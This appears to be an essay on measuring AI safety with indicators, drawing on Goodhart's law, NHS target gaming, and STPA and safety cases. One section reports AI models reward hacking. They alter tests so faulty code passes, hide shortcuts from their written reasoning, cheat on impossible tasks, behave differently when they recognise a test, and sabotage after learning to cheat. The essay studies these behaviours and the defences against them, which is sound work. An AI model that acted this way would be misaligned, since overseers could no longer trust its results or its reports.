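Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, trace how far the meaning of "safety" has already widened. They start from a common definition in safety engineering, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed that the meanings of words for harm tend to broaden over time. For example, "bullying" once meant intentional, repeated aggression among children against someone weaker, but it now includes unkindness between adults at work and single acts that nobody intended as bullying.

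According to Fearnley and Habli, "safety" in AI has widened to include new kinds of harm, such as discrimination, the erosion of democracy and human extinction, as well as milder harms, such as anxiety or low mood after long conversations with a chatbot. They attribute much of this widening to the technology, because AI, unlike a nuclear plant, can flatter a lonely person or spread false news.

Fearnley and Habli see benefits in broadening the meaning of "safety": people who assess a system's risks look at more of its effects, and developers have to specify which harms they mean when they argue that it is safe. But they also describe disagreement within the field about what safety should cover. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained after the 2023 AI Safety Summit that "safety" had been stretched to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared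 the broader meaning to making the US workplace safety agency responsible for discrimination and layoffs. Companies can also exploit the vagueness by presenting a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety. Fearnley and Habli decline to judge whether the expansion is good overall, but they warn that treating everything as a safety issue could leave the word "operationally meaningless".

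The formal definition is especially vulnerable to this problem because a single breach is enough to classify a system as unsafe. Suppose a company adds indicators until it has 50, and each has an independent 1% chance of crossing its limit in any window through noise alone. The system will count as unsafe in 39% of windows (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) even if nothing is wrong. The company could loosen the limits to avoid false alarms, but it would miss more real problems.

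A narrow definition has the opposite problem. Under the engineering definition, the Maryland tutor was safe regardless of its effect on grades. Whether Grok's images would count as a harm is debatable, since that definition traditionally covers psychological injury only when it is severe. This can mislead people, because many don't treat "safe" as a technical term and will assume that somebody has checked a "safe" product for the harms they care about.

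NIST's framework uses "safe" in roughly the engineering sense, for systems that do not endanger life, health, property or the environment, and lists safety alongside other qualities such as fairness, privacy and security. A university can then treat lost learning as a reason to withhold a tutor without first agreeing on what "safe" means or calling the tutor unsafe. The objection to a wide definition is a good reason to limit what "safe" covers, but not to leave a harm uncounted. A company that prefers the narrow sense should say which harms and which people its claim covers, because a student deciding whether to rely on a tutor needs to know that nobody has tested its effect on learning.

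## Gaming of indicators by people and by AI models

A company's indicators can cover every harm it cares about and still stop reflecting those harms once something depends on the figures. A manager whose job depends on a number has a reason to find the easiest way to improve it, and training can push an AI model to do the same. People usually call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, an economist who studied British monetary policy. He wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it to control something.

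### Four ways a measure loses touch with its goal

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that can break the link between a goal and the measure used as a proxy for it.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a company tests 50 versions of an assistant and releases the one with the best safety score. Each score reflects both quality and luck, so the winner is probably lucky as well as good. If luck accounts for half the variation in scores, a version that scores 10 points above average is typically only 5 points better than average. Every imperfect measure has this flaw, but the company can get a fairer estimate by testing the winner again on new questions.

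Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure moves outside the range in which people checked it. Among versions of a model that refuse between 80% and 95% of dangerous requests, a higher refusal rate may well mean less harm. But a version that refuses 99.99% may do so by rejecting anything that mentions a drug, including a question from a parent whose child has swallowed tablets.

In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure without changing the goal. Google's engineers found that support tickets usually rise when a service is failing, so a low number suggests that users are happy. If managers make the complaint form harder to find, the number falls but users are no happier.

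Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. If a bank pays its staff a bonus for keeping data leaks under ten a month, they may record the tenth as a formatting error. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be useful, and that regressional Goodhart doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. Distinguishing the two still helps in choosing a remedy, because fresh test questions correct for luck but don't stop staff from relabeling leaks.

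El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of pushing a measure higher depends on the tail of the distribution of gaps between the measure and the goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. If the tail is long, pushing the measure higher can become useless for the goal (the weak form of Goodhart's law) or harmful to it (the strong form).

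A limit creates less pressure to game an indicator than an instruction to get the highest possible score, because a company safely within the limit gains nothing by improving its score further. But the remaining pressure is concentrated on cases close to the limit, as it was in the English ambulance service.

### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

From 2001, the English health department rated each organization in the National Health Service (NHS) yearly from zero to three stars, based on about 50 targets. It published the ratings, and managers of poorly rated organizations could lose their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) call this regime "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet central planning.

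One target, dating from 1996, required ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies (Category A calls) within eight minutes. Some ambulance services managed only 40% in 1999–2000. The target became a key part of the star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service managed nearly 70%.

Some of this improvement was false. If staff record times honestly, the number of calls at each response time should decline fairly smoothly from six minutes to nine. Some services instead had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified slightly slower responses as taking eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" times to bring them under the limit.

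Ambulance services also differed in what they counted, classing anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of emergency calls as Category A. The rules did not make clear when to start timing a response. Critics alleged that some services had moved ambulance depots from the countryside to towns, which would improve the average response time but leave rural patients waiting longer.

Hospitals also gamed their targets. To meet a four-hour limit on time in the emergency department, some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could see them in time. Another target gave hospitals 12 hours to move an emergency patient to a bed, so some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. The eye department of one large hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight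 over two years.

Bevan and Hood also warn about basing targets on past performance. Soviet planners did this, so a factory manager who far exceeded one year's plan faced a much harder one the next. Sensible managers therefore beat the plan by 5% but never by 25%. Aviation's alert levels, which authorities calculate from earlier years, could create the same incentive if managers' careers depended on them.

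Nobody systematically audited the NHS figures, so Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the improvement was real. Patient surveys offer a rough check. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they had. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but if they do so in the same way each year, waits did improve, though by much less than the reported 96% would suggest.

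### Waiting lists in England and Scotland

Better evidence comes from a comparison with Scotland, which had a similar health service but no strong sanctions for missing targets. England reduced its maximum wait for a planned hospital admission from 18 months in March 2001 to 9 months in March 2004. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared the two countries before and after this policy began. Besides the official waiting lists, they used records that hospitals make when patients leave, which neither government used to check the targets. From these records they reconstructed who had been waiting at each date, and their estimates give these yearly averages:

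| Share of people on the list waiting more than | England, 1997–98 | England, 2003–04 | Scotland, 1997–98 | Scotland, 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 27.1% | 18.4% | 16.0% | 17.6% |
| 9 months | 14.3% | 7.3% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 12 months | 6.5% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

Long waits became much rarer in England but not in Scotland. The estimated effect of the English policy shrank but did not disappear when Propper and colleagues allowed for differences in staffing. They could not separate the effect of the targets from that of the sanctions or of publishing each hospital's results.

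However, the official English figures understated long waits. They put the share of people waiting more than 12 months at 4.8% in 1997–98 and almost zero in 2003–04, when discharge records still showed 2.9%. Part of the gap was innocent, because the official count restarted a patient's waiting time when the patient postponed an admission. But anyone relying on that count would have thought that waits of over a year had almost ended.

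Both sets of figures start when a doctor decides to admit the patient, so neither would reveal a delay before that decision. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes a study by Marques and colleagues, covering 2006 to 2009, which found that official waits fell drastically while patients' total waits did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer in a "work-up" period before they joined the list. The study covers later years than the comparison with Scotland, but hospitals could have delayed patients the same way in the earlier period.

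The shorter waits do not seem to have made care worse overall. OHE (2016), a health economics research body, reports that a follow-up to the Scottish comparison found no loss of quality as measured by death and readmission rates. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) found that the four-hour emergency target cut affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes. The target also led doctors to treat patients more intensively and admit more of them, which Gruber and colleagues regard as a distortion of medical decisions. Yet deaths among these patients fell by 14%, and the evidence suggests that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, saved lives.

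Health care targets in England led some staff to falsify records and one hospital to neglect patients who went blind, but other patients got faster care and some probably survived because of it. Evidence of gaming is therefore not enough to show that a target has failed. The official figures may still be inaccurate even when care has improved, and their accuracy matters more when people use them to define safety.

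### Meeting a target on paper

Companies that run technical services can also improve their figures without improving the service. In March 2017, Ofcom announced a £42 million fine for BT, according to WiredGov's *BT to be fined £42m for breaching contracts with telecoms providers* (2017). BT's network arm, Openreach, had to install high-speed business lines within 30 days or compensate the telecoms companies that had ordered them. The contracts let Openreach extend the deadline for problems beyond its control, according to Silicon UK's *Ofcom Fines BT £42m For Breaching Ethernet Contract Commitments*. In 2013 and 2014, Openreach applied extensions retrospectively, which reduced the compensation it owed without getting any line installed sooner.

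Ofcom also found that Openreach had not properly notified customers about extensions or paid the right compensation after appeals. Openreach's chief executive apologized and accepted the findings in a statement from BT. The investigation began with a complaint from Vodafone, one of the affected companies, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom scuppers BT's 'deemed consent' ploy*. Vodafone had a reason to check BT's figures because it was losing money. There may be no one with a similar reason to check an AI company's indicators, particularly when the harm falls on people who have no contract with the company.

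Contracts need some exclusions, since an engineer cannot install a line in a building that the landlord has locked. But excluding too many cases can change the result. According to its published figures, Scotland met its guarantee that nobody would wait more than 12 months for hospital admission. These figures excluded patients who had postponed treatment, had low clinical priority or fell under certain other codes. In December 2002, the excluded patients made up 28% of the people waiting. When Propper and colleagues included them, on average about 12% of the people on the list had waited more than a year.

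The choice of denominator can have a similar effect. Scotland later set a target that, of the patients who completed treatment, 90% should do so within 18 weeks, and it reached 92% in December 2011. Gooroo's *Waiting times soar as Scotland's backstop fails* argues that hospitals achieved this by treating fewer patients who had already passed the limit. A hospital that treats 100 patients, 80 of them on time, scores 80%. If it postpones treatment for 12 of the 20 late patients, it scores 91% (80 ÷ 88). An online service that measures response times only for completed requests could similarly improve its score by abandoning slow requests.

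An operator can also exploit the measurement window. In surveys by the British Medical Association, doctors reported that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when the government measured emergency waits. For an online service, a target of 99.9% availability over a 30-day month allows 43.2 minutes of downtime, so an 80-minute outage would breach it. But if the outage starts 40 minutes before midnight on the last day of the month, each month counts only 40 minutes and both meet the target. An operator who expects risky maintenance to cause an outage could schedule it for that night. A rolling window prevents this because it counts all 80 minutes together.

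### When training does the gaming

An AI model can learn to game an indicator without anyone intending it, whereas a hospital manager has to think of a trick and be willing to use it. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that scores well, including what researchers call reward hacking, such as when a programming model alters the tests so that faulty code passes.

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left adversarial Goodhart out of its analysis because the models it studied were not powerful enough to manipulate their measure deliberately, but it warned that future models might be. *Why do models task game* found, in experiments with the 2026 model DeepSeek v4 Pro, that the model's willingness to exploit a task depended partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's abilities, which makes its behaviour much closer to that of the ambulance services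 than to a simple bad habit.

#### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets developers look for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally penalized a model for discussing shortcuts in this reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report:

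| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| How often the reasoning contained terms related to shortcuts | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the finished solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who watched only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to how many shortcuts there were, every 1,000 shortcuts at the start became 1,260 by the end, and the silent ones increased from 112 to about 459.

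In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. But the run was small and not part of any released model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

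Gaming in training may also affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. According to *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to commit sabotage and cooperate with malicious users. The UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with openly available models in 2026. Those models learned to cheat consistently, but the wider misbehaviour appeared only in some cases. If the effect occurs in deployed systems, a badly designed indicator could make a model more dangerous as well as hide the danger.

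#### Models that recognize a test

Developers including Anthropic and OpenAI have reported in their system cards (documents that describe a model's testing) that models sometimes recognize a test and then behave differently. The assessment of chemical and biological risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

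The effect on an indicator can be large. If r is the share of test requests that the model recognizes, a is its failure rate on those, and b is its failure rate on requests it takes for real use, then:

measured failure rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose a model recognizes 80% of tests, and fails 0.1% of the time when it recognizes a test and 1% of the time otherwise. Its measured failure rate is 0.28%, but its rate in real use will be close to 1%, unless it often mistakes users for testers. A larger test would only estimate the 0.28% more precisely. The rule of three has the same weakness, because it assumes that the model treats test requests and real requests alike.

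Bevan and Hood describe a human parallel in Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 of his patients and seems to have been able to stop when he thought he was under suspicion. A statistical method applied to old records would have identified him in 1988. But if he had known that officials were monitoring deaths, and at what level they would investigate, he would probably have kept deaths among his patients below that level.

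### Defences against gaming

Shipman's case illustrates the value of held-out measures, which developers or regulators keep separate from anything they reward. In England, discharge records served as a held-out measure. They confirmed that waits had fallen but showed that the official claim about year-long waits was too favorable. In Google's training run, finished solutions showed signs of shortcuts that the model's reasoning no longer revealed. The evidence that held-out measures detect gaming is therefore fairly strong. However, they work only if their errors differ from those of the main indicator. The discharge records could not detect delays that occurred before the measured wait began. OpenAI's trials of GPT-4o had a similar weakness because they relied on the same kind of user ratings as the training.

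Developers can also set tasks that a model cannot complete honestly, so that any apparent success must be cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of a set of impossible programming problems, and on 20% when told not to. For an earlier model, Opus 4.6, the rates were 45% and 37.5%. These tests give a clear result without a grader judging the model's motives. But a model that recognizes impossible tasks could behave well on them and cheat on ordinary ones.

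Audits have a good record of finding false figures, but it is less clear how well they deter them. In 2002 auditors made spot checks at 41 NHS organizations and found reporting errors at 19, including deliberate misreporting at three. An earlier audit found that nine organizations had improperly altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records, and five of these cases emerged only after outsiders applied pressure. Auditors also need different incentives from the people they check. Soviet supervisors often tolerated or encouraged gaming because their superiors judged them by the same figures. This is one argument for letting outside evaluators examine AI companies' results.

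Bevan and Hood recommend random checks, so that people know the rules but not when an inspector will come. They compare this to speed cameras, since drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are switched on. If staff have falsified 60 records, auditors who examine only 5% of all records at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one false record (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), though they still have to recognize it as false. Hospitals' preparations for the measured period are good evidence that predictable checks encourage gaming. But Bevan and Hood present no trial of random checks, and they expect such checks only to reduce the problem.

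For an AI model, random checks work best on real conversations that the developer selects afterwards. The model cannot recognize these as tests and behave differently, because nothing distinguishes them from other conversations while they are taking place. However, these checks come too late to prevent harm from a newly released model, and they require people to read users' conversations. Developers also still need to test whether a model can help build a weapon, since they should not wait for a user to try.

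The remaining defence is to observe some indicators without rewarding or penalizing them. Google's comparison run supports this, because the model kept mentioning its shortcuts when it wasn't penalized for doing so. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, found that a weaker model could read a stronger model's reasoning and catch it cheating, and that this can work far better than monitoring only the stronger model's actions. It also found that rewarding clean reasoning can improve behaviour when training pressure is light, so a small penalty may look successful at first.

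A developer who sees cheating in a model's reasoning can fix the task that allowed it. Rejecting any model whose reasoning mentions cheating is riskier, because this favours models that cheat without mentioning it. However, choosing among a few finished models creates far less pressure towards hidden cheating than training does.

Indicators that no one is rewarded for meeting are hard to reconcile with a definition of safety as limits on indicators. Under that definition, every indicator on the list helps decide whether a system counts as safe, so a company that wants to launch has a reason to push all of them below their limits. It could protect some measures from gaming by keeping them off the list. But if one of those measures revealed a serious danger, the company would have to ignore the danger or admit that staying within its limits had not made the system safe.

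## Hazard analysis and safety cases as a different use of indicators

A company can escape this dilemma by using indicators without defining safety by them. In hazard analysis, engineers look for conditions that could lead to a loss and redesign the system to avoid them. They can also attach indicators to a safety case and watch for measurements that would prove the case's argument wrong.

### Losses, hazard states and control loops

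Google's reliability engineers use a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who holds that safety is a property of a whole system and that people cannot establish it by checking the parts one at a time. Nolan (2020), in *Constraints and Controls*, retells one of her examples. A fighter pilot on a training exercise aimed at another aircraft, selected a tube that held a dummy missile, and fired. An antenna was in front of that tube, so the plane's software switched to a different one, which held a live missile. The pilot chose correctly and the software worked as designed, so a reliability score for either one would have shown no fault.

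Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), in *STPA for Software Systems*, divide the analysis into four steps:

1. List the losses that nobody will accept, and the hazard states that could lead to them. A hazard state is a condition of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside circumstances turn bad, even though nothing has yet gone wrong.
2. Draw the system as control loops. In each loop a controller, which can be a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about its state.
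3. For each command, list the circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard state. Analysts call this an unsafe control action.
4. Work out how each unsafe control action could come about. The fault may lie in the controller's decision, in the feedback it received, in the path its command took, or in the process that should have carried the command out.

There are four kinds of unsafe control action. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, teach them with the example of an engineer who can return an online service to its previous version when a new one causes trouble:

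| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes a required action | The engineer leaves the new version running while it corrupts data |
| The action is wrong or inadequate | The engineer returns to a version with a security flaw |
| The action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The engineer acts long after customers begin to see errors |
| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | The engineer stops partway, so some customers still get the faulty version |

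### The 2021 quota outage

Google's engineers illustrate the method in their USENIX article with an outage from 2021. Google gives each of its internal services a quota of computing resources. If a service consistently uses less than its quota, a program called the rightsizer reduces the quota. Before the outage, the rightsizer received a usage figure for one critical service that was far below its actual usage, and calculated a new quota to match. Google's system held the cut for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but nobody received notice of it. When the waiting period ended, the cut took effect and caused a significant outage.

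| Part of the analysis | The quota system |
|---|---|
| Loss | A critical service goes down |
| Hazard state | A cut that would starve the service is pending and nobody knows |
| Control loops | The rightsizer sets quotas and receives usage figures; engineers can cancel a cut if they know about it |
| Unsafe control actions | The rightsizer cuts the quota below what the service needs; the engineers do not cancel the cut |
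| Causes | The usage figure was wrong; no notice reached the engineers |

The rightsizer's cut is the second kind of unsafe control action, and the engineers' failure to cancel it fits the first. Both came from bad feedback. Before the analysis, Google's engineers had focused much more on the program that adjusts the quotas than on the complicated calculation that supplies its usage figures. They have since found the same imbalance in many other systems.

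### Why a tighter target would not have helped

Google published more about a very similar outage that happened on 14 December 2020. SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week’s outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020) quotes the company's report. In October, Google had begun moving its account service to a new quota system but left parts of the old one in place, and these reported the service's usage as zero. A grace period delayed the resulting quota cut. Google's automatic checks against unintended cuts did not cover the case of a single service reporting zero usage. When the cut took effect, people could not log in to Gmail, YouTube and other products for 47 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage*.

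Suppose Google had judged this service by the share of logins that succeeded over 30 days. If every login failed, the outage would breach a 99.9% target after 43 minutes and a 99.999% target after 26 seconds. The stricter target would therefore be breached about 43 minutes sooner. But the false readings began at least six weeks before the outage, and during that time this fault would not have counted against either target.

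A target for the rightsizer itself would have been no better, because it reliably turned the usage figure into a quota, as its designers intended. It could have scored 100% on the day it scheduled the damaging cut.

A different indicator could have helped. Google could have measured each service's actual usage by a second, independent method and counted the pending cuts that would take a service below that usage, with a limit of zero. The count would have crossed its limit weeks before the outage, though someone would still have had to look at it. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes an outage much like the one in 2021, in which signs of the coming change were available for 30 days but no engineer was monitoring them.

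This indicator is easy to think of once the outage has happened, and the engineers do not say whether they analysed the rightsizer before or after it failed. Flaws that they found in advance are better evidence.

### Google's results

Klein and colleagues analysed a system that keeps road closures on Google Maps up to date. An outside organization sends Google complete lists of closed roads. The system compares each list with the previous one and passes only the changes to Maps. Suppose the message that closes 25th Street gets lost. The street is also on the next list, so the system finds no change and doesn't resend the message, and Maps keeps showing the street as open. The flaw is the assumption that Maps always matches the last list, not a failure of any component. Comparing each new list with what Maps actually shows would fix it.

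An indicator that measures the message delivery rate would not reveal this flaw. If 99.9% of messages arrive, one closure in 1,000 stays missing for as long as the road is closed. With the better design, the next list would prompt a second attempt. If failures of the two attempts are independent, only one closure in a million would still be missing after both, even though the delivery rate is the same.

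Thomas and colleagues report that the analysis took 26 engineer-hours and found seven critical flaws in a design that Google had already approved. They estimate that finding the flaws later would have added weeks or months, and they credit STPA with preventing an outage that would have affected every user in a region. The USENIX article says an analysis usually takes some "engineer-weeks" and that the work has uncovered hundreds of scenarios that could lead to losses. *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026) reports that Barroso has applied STPA and a companion method for studying past incidents to dozens of critical systems over five years.

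All these results come from Google's own staff and from Thomas, who teaches the method and works at the same university as Leveson. Without a comparison, nobody can tell how many of the seven flaws an ordinary review would have caught, or how many of the hundreds of scenarios would have occurred. The most persuasive result may be that, according to Thomas and colleagues, STPA has several times identified a critical flaw weeks before it led to a major outage. These cases are good evidence that the method finds real dangers, although they do not say how many predictions did not come true. The cases also show that finding a flaw doesn't prevent an outage if nobody fixes it in time.

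Google can still be in a hazard state without noticing. Willison (2025) quotes its report on an outage in June 2025. On 29 May, Google added quota-checking code that could not handle errors properly. Google released it one region at a time, which should have exposed a fault early, but the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change. On 12 June somebody entered a policy with blank fields, which spread around the world within seconds and triggered the fault. Google had first used STPA in 2020, but having the method did not prevent this outage, whether or not anyone had applied it to this system.

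One obstacle is the shortage of people who can do the analysis well. Holthaus reports that Google's three-day workshop filled up within days of its announcement, but only about half of those who registered came. Most of those who came never tried STPA on their own systems. Beginners also need an expert's help, particularly in deciding how much detail to include, since a typical diagram of a Google system has only 10 to 15 boxes.

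### Indicators that can prove a claim wrong

Engineers who work on self-driving cars use indicators differently. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, in which developers break the overall claim that a product is safe into smaller claims and support them with evidence.

Developers need indicators after launch because they can never gather enough data beforehand. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) imagine a company that has collected 100 million miles of road data and tested its own cars for 10 million miles. A danger that arises once every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the data and a 90% chance of being absent from the tests. If there are 1,000 such dangers, the cars will meet one about every 100,000 miles. Koopman and Wagner propose that a company launch once it has good reason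 to expect acceptable safety, then look for signs that it was wrong, including near misses, without waiting for crashes to accumulate. They warn against using the promise of later updates to excuse low standards at launch.

The standard calls these signs safety performance indicators. Aviation uses the same term, but in UL 4600 each indicator must also be tied to a claim in the safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) gives the example of a camera that misses 1% of the things it should detect. Whether that is good enough depends on what the car's other sensors detect and on the safety case's claims about them. A measure of how smoothly the car takes corners is useful for passengers' comfort, but it is a safety performance indicator only if a safety claim depends on it.

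The difference from the formal definition of safety is a matter of logic. Under the formal definition, a system is safe if and only if all its indicators are within their limits. Under UL 4600, the inference runs in one direction:

indicator beyond its limit → the claim is false

indicator within its limit → the claim may be true or false

The second line follows because an indicator does not detect every way a claim can fail, as Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. The first line is a little too strong in practice, since a faulty sensor could also cause a breach. But engineers always have to find out what caused a breach. If the claim was wrong, they have to correct the argument and usually the product too. Meanwhile, they may have to slow the cars down, keep them out of certain areas or take the whole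 fleet off the road.

UL 4600 requires developers to include leading indicators, such as how often a car's emergency systems activate unexpectedly, and not only indicators that count losses after they happen.

A claim can itself allow for some incidents. Koopman and Kane describe a claim that a certain type of incident happens at most once in 100 million kilometres. A single incident does not disprove it, so engineers have to look at the whole fleet's record. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, a fleet that has driven 100 million kilometres has a 26% chance of two or more incidents, so two would be weak evidence against the claim. Four or more would be strong evidence, because the chance of that is only about 2%.

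### A worked example for a payment agent

Google's *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026) applies STPA to a conversational AI agent for a bank. One unsafe control action is making a payment without the customer's confirmation. To test for it, an engineer tells the agent, "If I save $500 this month, I'll buy that $2,000 laptop." The agent fails if it buys the laptop instead of treating this as a remark. The presentation does not report the agent's results.

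Passing this test, or a thousand like it, would be weak evidence that the agent never makes such a mistake. A stronger design adds a payment gate, a separate program that blocks any payment without a record of the customer's confirmation. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose rules of this kind, which a program outside the AI model enforces before each action. They built a simplified mathematical model of a calendar agent and had a computer search every sequence of actions up to a set length. The search quickly found ways for private data to leak into emails when the rules were absent, but found none when they were in place. The result depends on correctly labelling which data is private, and they had not yet built the rules into a working agent.

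The bank's safety case could include two claims about payments, each with an indicator and a limit:

| | Claim about the gate | Claim about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No payment leaves the bank unless the customer has confirmed the amount and the recipient | The agent attempts an unconfirmed payment at most once per 10,000 payments |
| Indicator | Payments in the bank's ledger with no matching confirmation from the customer's phone | Attempts that the gate blocks ÷ all payments |
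| Limit | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| If the indicator crosses the limit | There is a way round the gate, so the bank stops the agent's payments until it finds the cause | The agent misunderstands customers more often than the bank assumed, so the bank restricts it and investigates |

Suppose the agent makes a million payments a month. An error budget based on a 99.99% target would allow 100 unconfirmed payments. The first would use 1% of the budget, and nothing would have to change. In the safety case, the first one shows that the gate does not work as the bank believed, and the same flaw might let thousands more through.

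The second indicator can give a warning before anyone loses money. If blocked attempts suddenly triple, the gate may still be working perfectly, but the bank is relying on it more than planned.

Both indicators could look perfect while customers lose money. People who see too many confirmation requests start to approve them without reading, a problem that Doshi and colleagues also mention. The ledger would then show a confirmation for every payment, including payments customers did not want. The claim about the gate would still be true, but the gate would no longer protect customers much. The bank would also need to show that customers understand what they approve, which it could test by phoning a sample of them.

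### What the analysts leave out

The four kinds of unsafe control action in STPA may cover every way an action can be unsafe, but analysts still have to think of the losses, the controllers and the circumstances. Klein and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe STPA's output as a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss". Google's analysis of road closures lists three losses: users' trust, the product's mission, and bad publicity. It does not list injury to a driver who follows the map onto a closed road. The analysis still found the flaw that could send a driver there, but a team that leaves out a loss may also leave out hazards that lead only to that loss.

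Doshi and colleagues reduce this risk by first listing everyone the system could affect, including people who never use it. For the calendar agent, that includes the other people at a meeting. They then ask what each group values and identify a possible loss for each value. For a user's privacy, the loss is the leak of a medical appointment to colleagues. The same exercise for Grok might have led xAI to list the women in the photographs. The method still depends on somebody thinking of the people affected and on managers acting on the findings.

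Doshi and colleagues limit their method to agents with one narrow job, because it is difficult to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent that people can ask to do anything. An analyst can list the circumstances in which cutting a quota is unsafe, but could never finish such a list for answering users' questions.

AI models can help analysts search further for hazards, but they bring risks of their own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to carry out STPA. The hazards it identifies include a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a report emailed while the tool's own checks still show errors.

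Safety cases have the same weakness, because an indicator can test only a claim that somebody has written down. Ratiu and colleagues list 11 ways a set of indicators could fail to protect a safety case, and propose further indicators to detect these failures. One would signal whenever a loss occurred but no indicator on the lower-level claims had crossed its limit. The GPT-4o update would have triggered it, since the model caused trouble after passing OpenAI's tests. With this check, a company would learn that its indicators are inadequate only after a loss. Ratiu and colleagues have not yet tested their proposal in practice.

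### No overall figure for risk

Neither method necessarily estimates how dangerous a system is. If analysts find 200 scenarios and engineers fix 180, the remaining 20 could be trivial or include the worst. Analysts also define a hazard state by what happens in the worst outside conditions, however unlikely, so they cannot tell from the list alone whether a driverless car is safer than a human driver or where a limited budget would save the most lives. Klein and colleagues rank possible fixes by impact and effort, which brings back some of the judgement about likelihood that the method leaves out.

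Supporters of STPA can answer that any such figure for an unprecedented event would be a guess, and that a false figure may do more damage than none. This is a good answer for a new kind of failure in a large group of AI agents, but a poor one for car crashes, because companies have enough data to calculate a crash rate. A safety case can include that rate as one of its claims, alongside others that protect particular groups, much as Koopman and Widen propose.

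There is also little evidence on whether STPA works better than other methods. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared it with two older ones. In fault tree analysis, engineers start from a failure and work back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. In failure mode and effects analysis, they consider what would happen if each component failed. Twenty-one students at the University of Stuttgart used the methods to find safety requirements for software. STPA was the most effective but took the longest. The sample is small and the students had learned the methods in tutorials, so the paper recommends a study of experts in industry. The experiment also does not settle whether a company would find more problems by spending the extra time on another method.

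Error budgets are no better than STPA or safety cases at estimating the risk of rare disasters. But a company should treat a completed STPA or safety case as a reason for some confidence, not as proof that it has found every hazard.

### Where error budgets still fit

A company can use these methods alongside error budgets. Nolan points out that targets and indicators already fit into Leveson's model. To keep any system under control, people need to specify how it should behave and get feedback on how it is behaving. A target specifies the behavior, an indicator provides the feedback, and an error budget is a way to control how fast developers release changes. Nolan adds that reliability engineers need other controls and feedback as well.

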